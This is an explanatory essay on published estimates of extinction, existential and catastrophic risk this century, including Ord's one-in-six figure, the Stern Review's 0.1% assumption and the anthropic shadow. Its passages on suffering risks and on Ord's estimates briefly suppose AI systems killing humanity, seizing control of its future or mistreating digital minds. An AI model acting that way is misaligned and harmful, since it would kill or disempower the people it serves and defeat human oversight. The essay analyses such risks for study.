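# Estimates of existential and catastrophic risk this century, and the gap between extinction and lasting terrible futures

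## What the estimates are estimates of

Philosophers, scientists and forecasters have published widely differing estimates of the chance that humanity will go extinct, or suffer another irreversible disaster, within about the next hundred years. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at one in six. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, quotes a 2023 study in which superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) gave a median probability of 1% for human extinction by 2100. Members of the public gave 5% when the researchers asked for a percentage, and one in 15 million when they asked for odds.

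Some of that spread comes from disagreement about how dangerous the world is. But one in six and 1% are also probabilities of different things over different periods, so any comparison has to start with definitions.

### Extinction, collapse and dystopia

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk of such a catastrophe. Potential here means everything that people and their descendants could still become, which Ord considers a great deal because the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. Humanity could lose this potential through extinction, or through an unrecoverable collapse, in which civilisation falls everywhere and the survivors never rebuild it. It could also lose it through an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation continues but can never leave a state with little or no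 value. Entering a state that lasts for a very long time, if not for ever, is usually called lock-in.

To cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments people live in, and leave the few survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce, as ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) points out in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the possible causes. Collapse and dystopia are harder to identify as existential catastrophes, because they count only if they never end. Ord excludes new dark ages, however terrible, if humanity could recover from them. Yet someone living through the collapse of civilisation could not tell whether humanity would recover. An estimate of existential catastrophe "in the next hundred years" therefore includes a judgement about the thousands of years after that, which an estimate of extinction does not need.

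The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an earlier definition. As ÓhÉigeartaigh reports it, a risk is existential if it could bring "Earth-originating intelligent life" to an early end or permanently ruin most of its potential to develop in desirable ways. The two definitions usually pick out the same events. They differ if humans die out but leave behind some other intelligent life that flourishes. That would be human extinction, but on Bostrom's wording it might not be an existential catastrophe.

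A global catastrophe, by contrast, is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity but leaves recovery possible. The threshold varies between studies. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković proposed 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation uses 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. The influenza of 1918, which killed between 1% and 5% of the people then alive, was a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Ćirković's standard but not by the Foundation's.

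Writers often conflate these categories. ÓhÉigeartaigh does so openly, telling readers that "existential" and "extinction" may be used interchangeably in a review concerned only with extinction. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023), an article by a data scientist, presents Ord's figure as the chance of extinction in its title, although its text correctly gives it as the chance of "existential catastrophe". Ord's total also covers collapse and dystopia, so it is not the probability that everyone dies.

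### Suffering and loss of control

None of these definitions involves suffering. A separate, much smaller literature covers suffering risks, or s-risks, and has no settled definition of them. *S-risks*, a profile of the field by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes efforts to prevent "vastly more suffering than has existed on Earth so far". It adds that people often use the term more narrowly, for outcomes worse than human extinction.

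A future can count as an s-risk on the wide definition without being worse than extinction. In a civilisation spread over many planets, where nearly all of the trillions of members live well, even a small share of miserable lives could add up to more suffering than the Earth has ever held, yet few people would prefer that humanity had died out instead. 80,000 Hours accordingly takes the possibility of suffering on an unprecedented scale seriously, but guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are very unlikely. Published probabilities of s-risks differ partly because of this distinction.

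Here, a *lasting terrible future* is a persistent state of the world with so much suffering that it is worse than extinction. The comparison involves a moral judgement as well as a prediction. Extinction leaves nobody to suffer or enjoy anything, so a future is worse only if the bad in it outweighs the good. People who give suffering extra weight will count more futures as worse than extinction.

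A dystopia need not make life worse than nothing. A regime that banned science and exploration forever, but kept its subjects fed and fairly content, would still destroy humanity's potential. As an example of an outcome worse than extinction, 80,000 Hours gives a totalitarian dictatorship under which people suffer indefinitely. Suffering could also continue after human extinction. In a footnote, 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that an advanced AI system kills all humans and continues to develop technology, in a world where animals or digital minds (conscious beings that run as software) still exist and are treated extremely badly. Extinction and a lasting terrible future can both happen, so adding their probabilities would count some outcomes twice.

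Another possible outcome is the permanent loss of human control, which need not involve death or misery. Ord describes a "slow slide into an AI-controlled future", in which people hand over an ever-larger share of power to AI systems and the future increasingly serves inhuman values. Ord counts this slide as an existential threat, but the forum writer MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, could not tell whether Ord's figure for "unaligned artificial intelligence" includes it, includes deliberate misuse of AI, or covers only the case in which a system seizes power. The ambiguity matters because AI is the largest single entry in Ord's list.

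| Outcome | Are people alive? | Existential catastrophe? | Lasting terrible future? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans die out and no other minds suffer afterwards | No | Yes | No |
| AI kills all humans and fills the world with suffering digital minds | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilisation falls and the survivors never rebuild it | Yes | Yes | Only if their lives are bad enough |
| A stagnant but bearable regime lasts for ever | Yes | Yes | No |
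| A dictatorship inflicts mass suffering for ever | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People live comfortably under AI systems they cannot remove | Yes | Depends on what the systems do with the future | No |
| A plague kills a tenth of humanity, which then recovers | Yes | No, a global catastrophe | No |

### Credence and frequency

*Interpretations of Probability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a radium atom, which has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year. This number is a frequency, the share of cases in which the event occurs, so physicists can check it by watching a very large collection of atoms and counting how many decay. Weather forecasts are a little different because tomorrow comes only once, as the data scientist's article explains. But a forecaster issues hundreds of forecasts, and is well calibrated if rain follows about one in six of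 those that gave it a one-in-six chance.

Human extinction allows neither check. It has never happened, and if it does, nobody will be left to record the result. A probability of extinction is therefore a credence, meaning how strongly someone believes that extinction will occur. Some theories interpret the probability of a one-off event differently. *Probability interpretations*, an encyclopedia article, describes the propensity view, on which a probability is a real tendency in the present state of things. Even if the world has such a tendency towards extinction, nobody has a way to measure it, so a published figure would still be somebody's credence about that tendency.

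A credence can rest partly on frequencies. Scientists can count the craters on the Moon to learn how often large asteroids strike, but they can't learn from the craters whether people could deflect an asteroid or survive the impact. titotal gives a more extreme example. Researchers compiled more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years and found that the death tolls follow a regular curve. Extending that curve to the whole human population gives a three in a billion probability of extinction by terrorism over the next fifty years. titotal advises against taking this number seriously. The data cover about three powers of ten in the number of deaths and the extension covers seven more, so a slight downward bend in the curve could make the probability a thousand times smaller.

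Anyone deciding how much to spend on each danger needs to know the sizes of the risks as well as their order. Chances of one in ten and one in eleven have the same order as chances of one in ten and one in a million, but they call for very different responses. So the data scientist is too cautious in saying that credences work best as a ranking, and that readers should take from Ord's figures only that he thinks AI far more dangerous than climate change, and climate change far more dangerous than asteroids. The complaint about calibration is stronger. A reader commenting on MichaelA's post suggests testing forecasters on more ordinary events and hoping that their accuracy carries over. That test is indirect, but it may be the only one there is.

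### From a yearly risk to a century's risk

Some sources give a risk per year, some a risk by 2100 and some a risk per century, so comparing them takes a little arithmetic. Let p be the chance that humanity goes extinct in a given year, provided it has survived until then. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − p, the chance of getting through two is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance of getting through a hundred is (1 − p)^100. The risk over the century is whatever remains:

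1 − (1 − p)^100

The Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on the economics of climate change, uses an extinction risk of 0.1% a year. At that rate, the chance of surviving a century is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%, so the risk over the century is about 9.5%. Adding up a hundred yearly risks would give 10%, which is slightly too high because it counts years that humanity might not live to see. The error grows with the rate. At 1% a year, the sum is 100%, but the true figure is about 63%.

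The formula can also convert a cumulative risk into a yearly rate. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of a forecasting tournament, does this for each risk R of extinction by 2100 with 1 − (1 − R)^(1/78), where 78 is the number of years from the start of 2023 to the end of 2100. By this method, a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 is about 0.013% a year, or about 1.3% over a full century. A one-in-six chance over a century is about 0.18% a year.

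All this assumes that the rate stays constant, which matters little over a century but a great deal over longer periods. *Extinction risk and longtermism* notes that at 0.1% a year, humanity has less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting another 10,000 years. It argues that a constant rate suits dangers such as asteroids and nuclear war, to which people remain exposed year after year, but not a danger like the arrival of superintelligent AI, which may end once humanity has survived it.

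Uncertainty about the annual rate also changes the chance of survival. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, whom the same essay cites, thinks 0.1% is at least ten times too high. Suppose 0.1% and 0.01% a year are equally credible. The chance of surviving 10,000 years is almost nothing at the higher rate and about 37% at the lower one, so the overall chance is the average of the two, about 18%. Averaging the rates instead gives 0.055% a year and a chance of about 0.4%, which is wrong.

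### Combining several risks

When several dangers threaten at once, and each is independent of the others, humanity has to survive them all, so the chances of survival multiply. The total risk is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If two independent risks are each 10%, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, which is close to their sum of 20%. Addition fails for larger risks, since five risks of 30% add up to an impossible 150%, while the same formula gives 83%.

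Assuming that these dangers are independent simplifies the calculation, but they probably aren't. Two independent catastrophes with a 10% chance each give a 19% chance of at least one. If the same failures of government lie behind both, the total is lower, and it falls to 10% if neither could happen without the other. Interactions can also raise the total. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but expects that it would badly weaken humanity's ability to cope with other threats. An author who assesses each danger alone, assuming a healthy civilisation, will miss this effect.

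### How the Stern Review's assumption became an estimate

The Stern Review's 0.1% is an assumption made for an economic calculation, though it has long been treated as a scientific finding. Nicholas Stern's team had to weigh the cost of cutting emissions now against harm to people who would live much later. Economists commonly give later welfare less weight. Stern's team rejected that as unfair to later generations, and discounted their welfare only because they might never exist. The team therefore multiplied welfare t years ahead by e^(−δt), which is the chance that humanity still exists after t years if fatal shocks arrive at a constant rate δ. They set δ at 0.1% a year.

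They did not derive that value from data on extinction. They had in mind shocks unrelated to climate change, and their usual example was a meteorite. They remarked that a risk of almost 10% a century seemed high, because humanity's long survival would be remarkable if the same rate had held in the past.

Ten years later, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) said that the Stern Review had "suggested" a 0.1% yearly chance of human extinction. According to *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), a commentary by a specialist in risk communication, a full-page pull-quote in the report called the number an "estimate" and concluded that, if it was correct, a typical person was over five times likelier to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. *The Atlantic* then based an article on the comparison, setting the 0.1% against a yearly chance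 of about 0.01% of dying in a crash. Two categories had also become confused, because Stern's figure was for human extinction, while the report's own threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity.

A critic on Tumblr explained the mistake, and a published correction to the report linked to the critique. *The Atlantic* also amended its text, but its note misprinted the figure as .01. By then, people were repeating the number without explaining where it came from. A summary on Slashdot, *Global Catastrophe, Even Human Extinction, Isn't All That Unlikely*, presented 0.1% a year as the risk of extinction from climate change or accidental nuclear war, although Stern's team had meant it to cover shocks other than climate change. The Australian student newspaper Woroni wrote that the Stern Review "put the risk of human extinction this century at 9.5 per cent". Even *Extinction risk and longtermism*,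 which criticises the constant rate in detail, introduces it as a probability that the Review "estimated".

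## What the record of natural disasters and human survival shows

Humans have survived too long for the risk of extinction from natural disasters to be as high as the Stern Review's 0.1% a year. At that rate, a species would have less than a 1 in 10^86 chance of lasting 200,000 years, and *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least that long.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this reasoning to set an upper limit on the risk from all natural causes together. Humanity's survival is evidence about undiscovered hazards as well as known ones, since people were exposed to both all along. Estimating the risk from each hazard on a list could miss those that nobody has discovered.

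### A ceiling on the natural risk

If the yearly rate of extinction from natural causes is a constant m, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−mt), as in the Stern Review's calculation. If m is 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is less than one in a million. If m is 1 in 87,000, it is about one in ten. Higher rates make survival even less likely, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the true rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Over a century, these two rates give extinction risks of about 0.7% and 0.1%.

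These numbers measure how well each rate fits the evidence. The probability that the true rate is that high also depends on what one believed beforehand. Someone who began by treating all rates as equally plausible would end up with a 10% credence that the rate exceeds 1 in 87,000 a year, while someone who began almost certain of a high rate would end up with a higher credence. The figure of 0.1% a century is an upper bound on the risk, not an estimate of it, and a rate of zero would fit the record best.

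The longer humans have survived, the lower the upper bound on the rate of extinction from natural causes. The figure of 200,000 years comes from fossils found in Ethiopia, but the species may be 315,000 years old, based on a skull from Morocco. One could also count from when the ancestors of modern humans split from those of the Neanderthals, or from when the genus *Homo* appeared.

| Start of the record | Length in years | Risk per century that makes survival a one-in-ten event | Risk per century that makes survival a one-in-a-million event |
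|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 0.11% | 0.7% |
| Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 0.07% | 0.4% |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| First members of *Homo* | 2 million | 0.01% | 0.07% |

If the rate varied, the same calculation limits its average over the period. That limit also applies today if the danger is no greater now than its past average. This seems a safe assumption for exploding stars, and for most natural hazards a large, widespread population with modern technology is probably harder to wipe out than a small one without it. Disease is less clear, because aeroplanes can carry a new infection to places it would once never have reached. Still, given this limit, anyone who thinks that natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year must also think that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times more dangerous.

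The last row of the table gives the lowest upper bound, but it is also the most disputable, because several species of *Homo* died out during those two million years and modern humans necessarily descend from a line that survived.

### Whether survivors can trust their own record

That difficulty applies to every row, because a species that died out early has no members left to study its history. If a species needs a very long time to develop science, every species that develops it will find a long history of survival behind it, however dangerous its planet. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom made this point about the Earth as a whole in a 2005 note. They argued that if intelligent observers take 4.6 billion years to evolve, the Earth's survival for that long cannot even rule out that catastrophes sterilise a typical region of space every thousand years. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas,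 2024) quotes and disputes their note.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) named this problem in *Anthropic Shadow*. The "shadow" is the set of past catastrophes that would have left nobody to discover them. In their example, a giant volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 100 such histories, 50 have no eruption and 50 have one, but people survive in only 5 of those 50. People are therefore alive in 55 histories, and they find a past eruption in 5 of them, or one in eleven. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times that. This ratio is larger for deadlier events. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that estimates based on history deserve no confidence.

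Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort their ceiling, using four models of how a species becomes able to study its own past. In the simplest model, this ability arises by chance, with the same probability each year. Even if it typically takes far longer than 200,000 years to arise, the ceiling of 1 in 14,000 rises only to about 1 in 12,000, and the ceiling of 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. The effect is small because species that develop this ability despite a high extinction rate usually do so quickly. If extinction typically comes after a thousand years and science after a million, the few species that reach science will mostly do so within a couple of thousand years, so their past will be much shorter than ours.

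The ceiling fails only if the delay before a species develops science is fixed or nearly fixed. If science always took exactly 200,000 years to arrive, every species that had just developed it would find that it had survived for 200,000 years, however high its risk of extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a fixed delay is implausible. They point out that people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Making art requires far less knowledge than carbon dating, but a gap that large within one species suggests that the timing depended a good deal on chance.

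Thomas thinks there was no bias to correct. He imagines Jill, who lives on Mars, where nothing threatens her species, and studies the Earth's geological record from there. She would exist whether or not an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, so her survival doesn't bias the record she sees, and she can estimate the rate of eruptions from their past frequency. Jack, on Earth, has the same data. The only extra thing he knows is that he is Jack, which is irrelevant to how often volcanoes erupt, so he can estimate the rate the same way.

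On this view, the factor of 5.5 is correct for predicting how often survivors will find an eruption in their past when the true chance is already known, but a geologist has counted the eruptions and wants to estimate the chance. In a simple example, there are equal numbers of violent and quiet planets, and the chance of an eruption in each period is one in two on violent planets and one in eleven on quiet ones. The inhabitants of some planets look back over eleven periods and find exactly one eruption, which they were lucky to survive. A quiet planet is about 72 times as likely as a violent one to have had exactly one eruption in that time, and the odds of surviving it are the same on both, so survival doesn't change the ratio. The inhabitants should conclude that their planet is probably quiet, just as the raw frequency suggests.

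Thomas finds a similar error in the 2019 calculation. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors took as given that humans survived long enough to become observers, and asked what the 200,000-year record adds. But that survival is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. Once it is counted, the likelihood of each rate m is e^(−mt) multiplied by a number that doesn't depend on m, so the original upper limits on the rate still hold, even with a fixed delay.

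This argument depends on Thomas's view that someone who knows the chance of an event should be exactly that confident that it occurs, even if the event would affect how many people ever exist. Some theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world imply otherwise, and Thomas expects this step to be controversial. In *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, Burock (2025) argues that selection of this kind is a general sampling problem with no special connection to observers.

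The ceiling doesn't depend much on who is right. If science arrives by a single chance step, the correction is less than a factor of two. It is larger if several steps are needed, but becomes severe only when an early arrival is extremely unlikely. Other species also provide a check, because people would be here to study their fossils however long those species had lasted. The highest mammal extinction rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected is about 0.02% a century. The typical species in the human family lasted between 620,000 and 970,000 years, which implies a rate of roughly 0.01% a century. Both figures are well below the ceilings from the 200,000-year record.

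### Asteroids and eruptions

The frequency of a particular kind of disaster is a further check, but only if we know how large the disaster has to be to kill everyone. By one recent estimate, a volcano ejects more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material in a single eruption about once every 17,000 years. If so, humanity has lived through about a dozen such eruptions, and they cannot usually be fatal to the species. The largest of the past two million years, at Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago, may have sharply reduced the human population, but archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived before and after it. Most other great apes show no sign of a population crash at that time, which makes it harder to argue that humans survived by a fluke.

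*Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* cites the French scientist Jean-Marc Salotti for odds of around 1 in 300 million of an extinction-level asteroid impact in the next century, based on the record of craters on the Moon. It contrasts this calculation from frequencies with Ord's personal judgement of 1 in 1,000,000. The comparison is misleading, because 1 in 300 million is not Salotti's estimate of the risk of extinction.

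Salotti (2022), in *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact*, considered only objects about 100 kilometres across, which would boil the upper ocean and sterilise the surface of the planet. Counts of lunar craters suggest between 0.03 and 0.37 such impacts in a billion years. The lower figure is about 1 in 300 million per century, and an extrapolation from the asteroids that now pass near the Earth gives nearly the same result. The risk in the next century is lower than this long-run average because the largest known near-Earth asteroid is only about 35 kilometres across, and astronomers would normally see a bigger one coming centuries ahead. Salotti thinks that would leave time to settle Mars.

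That leaves comets from the outer solar system, which might give less than six years' warning. Salotti estimates that about 1.5 giant comets are on orbits that cross the Earth's, that each returns about once in 165,000 years, and that each return has a 2.4 in a billion chance of a collision. Multiplying these gives a probability of 2.2 × 10^−12 for the next hundred years, or about 1 in 450 billion. He treats this as the risk of extinction, and warns that it could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred.

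Ord's figure is more than 400,000 times higher, mainly because he worries about much smaller objects. An asteroid about 10 kilometres across struck the Earth 66 million years ago, when the dinosaurs died out. Ord thinks another like it could threaten humanity, while Salotti thinks people would still find safe places to live. Objects over 5 kilometres across hit the Earth about once in 6 million years, or once in 60,000 centuries, so the risk per century would be one in a million if roughly one in seventeen of these impacts ended in existential catastrophe. Most of the gap between the two published figures therefore comes from a judgement about how people would cope, even though asteroid impacts are the best-measured hazard.

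### From past wars to future ones

Several writers have also tried to estimate the risk of extinction from the long record of past wars. They begin with a pattern that the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson found in the early twentieth century. As *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* explains, the frequency of wars falls as an inverse power of the number of deaths, so a single curve, known as a power law, describes both small and catastrophic wars. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted such a curve and found a 3 in 10,000 chance that any given war would kill at least 8 billion combatants. The researcher Stephen Clare used this to estimate the chance of an extinction-level war this century at about 1%.

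Vasco Grilo, in *Can a war cause human extinction*, objected that a power law has no upper limit, while a war can't kill more people than there are. Grilo calculated the share of the world's population that died in combat each year from 1816 to 2014, and assumed that an equal number of civilians died. He then fitted 111 types of curve to the deadliest tenth of the years and used each one to estimate the annual chance of a war killing everyone. The median estimate from the 100 best-fitting curves was 6.4 × 10^−14, or about 1 in 16 trillion.

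The data barely constrain this number. Even in the worst year, combatant deaths came to 0.15% of humanity, so the curves have to be extended more than 300 times beyond anything in the record. Of the 111 types of curve, 102 fit the data almost equally well, yet their estimates of the yearly risk range from zero to 15.7%. The power law gives about 0.012%, close to Clare's result. The high estimates hardly affect the median but largely determine the mean. Grilo found that the mean estimate from the 33 best-fitting curves is about 10^−13, and that adding the 34th raises it to about 6 in a million. Aaron Clauset, who has studied the statistics of war for two decades, told Grilo that "these calculations are fun, but they are not science". Grilo accepts that the estimates could be wrong by many powers of ten.

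Grilo's *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* estimates the annual risk of human extinction from nuclear war at 5.9 × 10^−12. This is the geometric mean of the figure from past wars and a second figure, 5.5 × 10^−10. Grilo calculated the second by multiplying the chances of a nuclear detonation, of a worldwide food shortage afterwards, and of extinction if that shortage occurred. Grilo set the chance of extinction in a shortage at one in a million because a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. A commenter pointed out that this is a mammal species' risk in an ordinary year, while the calculation requires its risk during a global famine.

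Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, applied the same kind of extrapolation to biological warfare. On their power law, about one war in 10,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. They assumed that a new war starts every two years, that biological weapons would be responsible for a tenth of wars that deadly, and that a tenth of those would lead to extinction. This gives an extinction risk of 5 × 10^−7 a year, almost 8 million times Grilo's figure for wars of every kind. They call their method naive and say it misses the main source of future risk, new technology.

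Extrapolating from past wars to human extinction makes sense only if the largest wars are scaled-up versions of smaller ones, and weapons that work in a new way make that assumption false. Battles fought with muskets, for example, can't show whether a later weapon could kill everyone. In a comment under *Can a war cause human extinction*, Clare argues that bombs, machine guns and globalisation had already changed how large a war could become by 1939, and that the possibilities have changed again since. About a third of the data come from before 1900. Grilo replies that conflict deaths as a share of population show no clear trend over six centuries, and that the area the world's nuclear weapons could destroy in a first strike has fallen by 89% since 1962. Those are good reasons to doubt that war has steadily become deadlier, but they don't show what a large nuclear war would do, because there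 has never been one.

A commenter on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* argues that when a model gives a risk of one in a trillion, nearly all of the real risk may lie in the chance that the model is wrong. If a program that should produce random digits prints 200 zeros in a row, the cause is almost certainly a bug, since a bug is vastly more likely than a 1 in 10^200 coincidence. Someone who gives 10% credence to a nuclear extinction risk of at least 0.001% a year should put the overall annual risk at no less than 0.0001%, even if other models imply a much lower figure. Grilo answers that some tiny probabilities are reasonable, such as the chance that a person will grow to be ten metres tall. But that confidence rests on billions of measured people and a good understanding of how they grow. We have nothing comparable for nuclear war, so an estimate near 10^−12 is far too confident.

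### New technologies and dystopia

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. If only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their highest upper limit on the yearly risk from natural causes. They admit that this is speculative, and the one-in-a-thousand figure is only an illustration.

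We can learn little about such risks from having survived them so far. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and by the same formula, the extinction rate would have to be about 2.8% a year for the chance of surviving that long to fall to one in ten. Over a century, that rate would mean a 94% chance of extinction. Our survival since 1945 is therefore compatible with almost any view of nuclear risk that anyone holds. The record is even shorter for engineered diseases and advanced AI.

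The fossil record also provides no evidence about the other kinds of existential catastrophe, permanent collapse and lasting dystopia. Civilisation did not exist for nearly all of the past 200,000 years, so human survival in that time is no guide to whether a collapsed civilisation would recover. It is no guide to the risk of dystopia either, since a species can survive in misery for a very long time. The relevant evidence on dystopia is how long oppressive regimes have lasted, and that history covers a few thousand years at most. Another commenter on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* thinks that most of the existential risk from nuclear war is indirect, and that some of it comes through dystopia. A war that wrecked the present nuclear powers could release hidden stocks of biological weapons, or leave a dictatorship in control of advanced AI and able to make its rule permanent.

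## Ord's one in six and other single authors' figures

Probabilities for the risks from engineered diseases and advanced AI have to come largely from judgement, because these risks can't be worked out by counting fossils or craters. Toby Ord published the most comprehensive set of such judgements in *The Precipice*. For each danger, he gave an approximate chance that it will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years, or by about 2120.

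| Danger | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| **All natural risks** | **1 in 10,000** | **0.01%** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
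| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| **All human-made risks** | **1 in 6** | **17%** |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** | **17%** |

Ord does not class "naturally" arising pandemics as a natural risk, because modern society has changed how diseases emerge and spread.

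### What each row rests on

The natural risks are the only ones for which Ord's estimates rest mainly on records. *Summary of The Precipice*, a series of forum posts about the book, explains that astronomers have probably found every near-Earth asteroid more than 10 kilometres across, and that none of them will hit the Earth this century. Astronomers put the chance of a stellar explosion close enough to destroy 30% of the ozone layer at about 1 in 5 million. Ord's figure for an existential catastrophe from this cause is 200 times lower, which allows for the many such explosions that people would survive.

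Ord infers an upper limit on the total natural risk from the record of human survival. In the podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he said the total is below about 1 in 2,000 a century. His best guess is 1 in 10,000.

Science can rule out some routes to catastrophe from climate change and nuclear war, but it can't supply a probability. Ord wanted to assure readers that the Earth would not become like Venus, with its oceans evaporated and all complex life dead. He found a paper in *Nature* concluding that no amount of carbon dioxide could cause this, but he thought a single paper could justify only so much confidence. Scientists were also less sure about a "moist greenhouse", which might add 40°C. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a lecture of February 2024, Ord said he had not given a higher figure for nuclear war partly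 because he knew of no scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to human extinction. He gives 1 in 1,000 to allow for the science being wrong or incomplete.

These two rows leave out how one danger makes another worse. Ord thinks war between great powers effectively contributes more than a percentage point of existential risk, over ten times the figure in the nuclear row. He guesses that climate change adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage points by straining international relations and diverting attention and money from other threats. That extra risk would appear in other rows, such as those for pandemics and AI.

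Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is over 300 times his figure for natural ones, and Wiblin and colleagues asked him why. He replied that evolution favours germs that kill only when killing helps them spread, whereas someone designing a weapon can aim directly at killing as many people as possible. Ord worries about military programmes, and about cults that want to kill everyone but have far fewer resources. He thought that little of the risk came from "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists make a germ deadlier or more infectious in order to study it, because the result is still quite similar to the wild strain. That is hard to reconcile with his 2024 lecture, where he listed such research among the sources of extreme pandemics that had most concerned him when he wrote the book. Either way, he gives good reasons for ranking engineered pandemics far above natural ones, but those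 reasons would support a figure of 1 in 300 about as well as his 1 in 30.

Ord supports the AI row with a short calculation. He sees about a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity within the century and, if they do, a 20% chance that humanity fails to stay in charge of its future. Multiplying the two gives 10%. He is concerned because humans, rather than orangutans, control the planet's future thanks to their intelligence and their ability to communicate and work together. A system that surpassed people in those abilities could take control from them. Readers can also substitute their own numbers. Anyone who now considers superhuman AI almost certain this century, and who accepts Ord's 20%, would put the AI row at about 20% and the total at about 27%.

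Researchers have no record or mechanism to study for unforeseen dangers. Ord observed in the same interview that people discovered many of the known threats only in the past hundred years, and he saw no particular sign that the discoveries were running out. His remark also covered natural hazards, but the survival record sets no limit on the danger from inventions that don't exist yet. Experts have also failed to foresee dangerous technologies shortly before they arrived. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", and within a few years he was overseeing the first reactor. This history is a strong argument for including a row for unforeseen dangers, but it gives little help in choosing a number for it.

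The "other" row covers dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens, and radical scientific experiments. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Michael Aird, writing as MichaelA, was surprised that Ord put the risk from this group at 20 times that of nuclear war. If the group's 1 in 50 were split evenly, each of the five dangers would get 0.4%, still four times the risk from nuclear war. Ord presumably doesn't think aliens are that dangerous, so Aird concludes that Ord must rate one or two of the others, perhaps dystopias and nanotechnology, well above nuclear war. The table has no separate figure for dystopia.

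### The total and the effort it assumes

The rows for human-made risks add up to about 19%. If the risks are independent, their combined probability is about 17.8%, which rounds to one in six. Four rows (AI, engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks and other risks) make up 98% of the sum. Without AI, the total would be just under 9%. The best-studied dangers on the list, from asteroids to climate change, hardly affect the total.

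Ord made these estimates expecting humanity to recognise the importance of existential risk and take significant steps to reduce it. If everyone carried on as usual, he thinks the risk would be about twice as high, or one in three. He compares the century to Russian roulette with one bullet in the gun, or two if nobody makes the effort. The one in six therefore depends partly on a political forecast, and a reader who shares all of Ord's views about technology but expects governments to do nothing should start from one in three. Because the one in six already includes the expected benefit of safety work, subtracting that benefit from it would count it twice.

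### A factor of three

Ord says in the caption to his table that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". If only the AI estimate were three times too high, the total would be about 12%, and if it were three times too low, about 36%. If the four largest estimates were all off by a factor of three in the same direction, the total could be as low as 6% or as high as 47%.

Aird still found the caveat remarkably confident for such a subject, and suspected that the estimates could be wrong by several powers of ten even after years of research. A reader replied that the factor of three may come from rounding. Ord gives many of his estimates to the nearest power of ten, and on a logarithmic scale the halfway point between adjacent powers of ten is a factor of about 3.2 from each. So "the right order of magnitude" and "within a factor of 3" mean nearly the same thing. This doesn't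 explain why anyone should expect the order of magnitude to be right.

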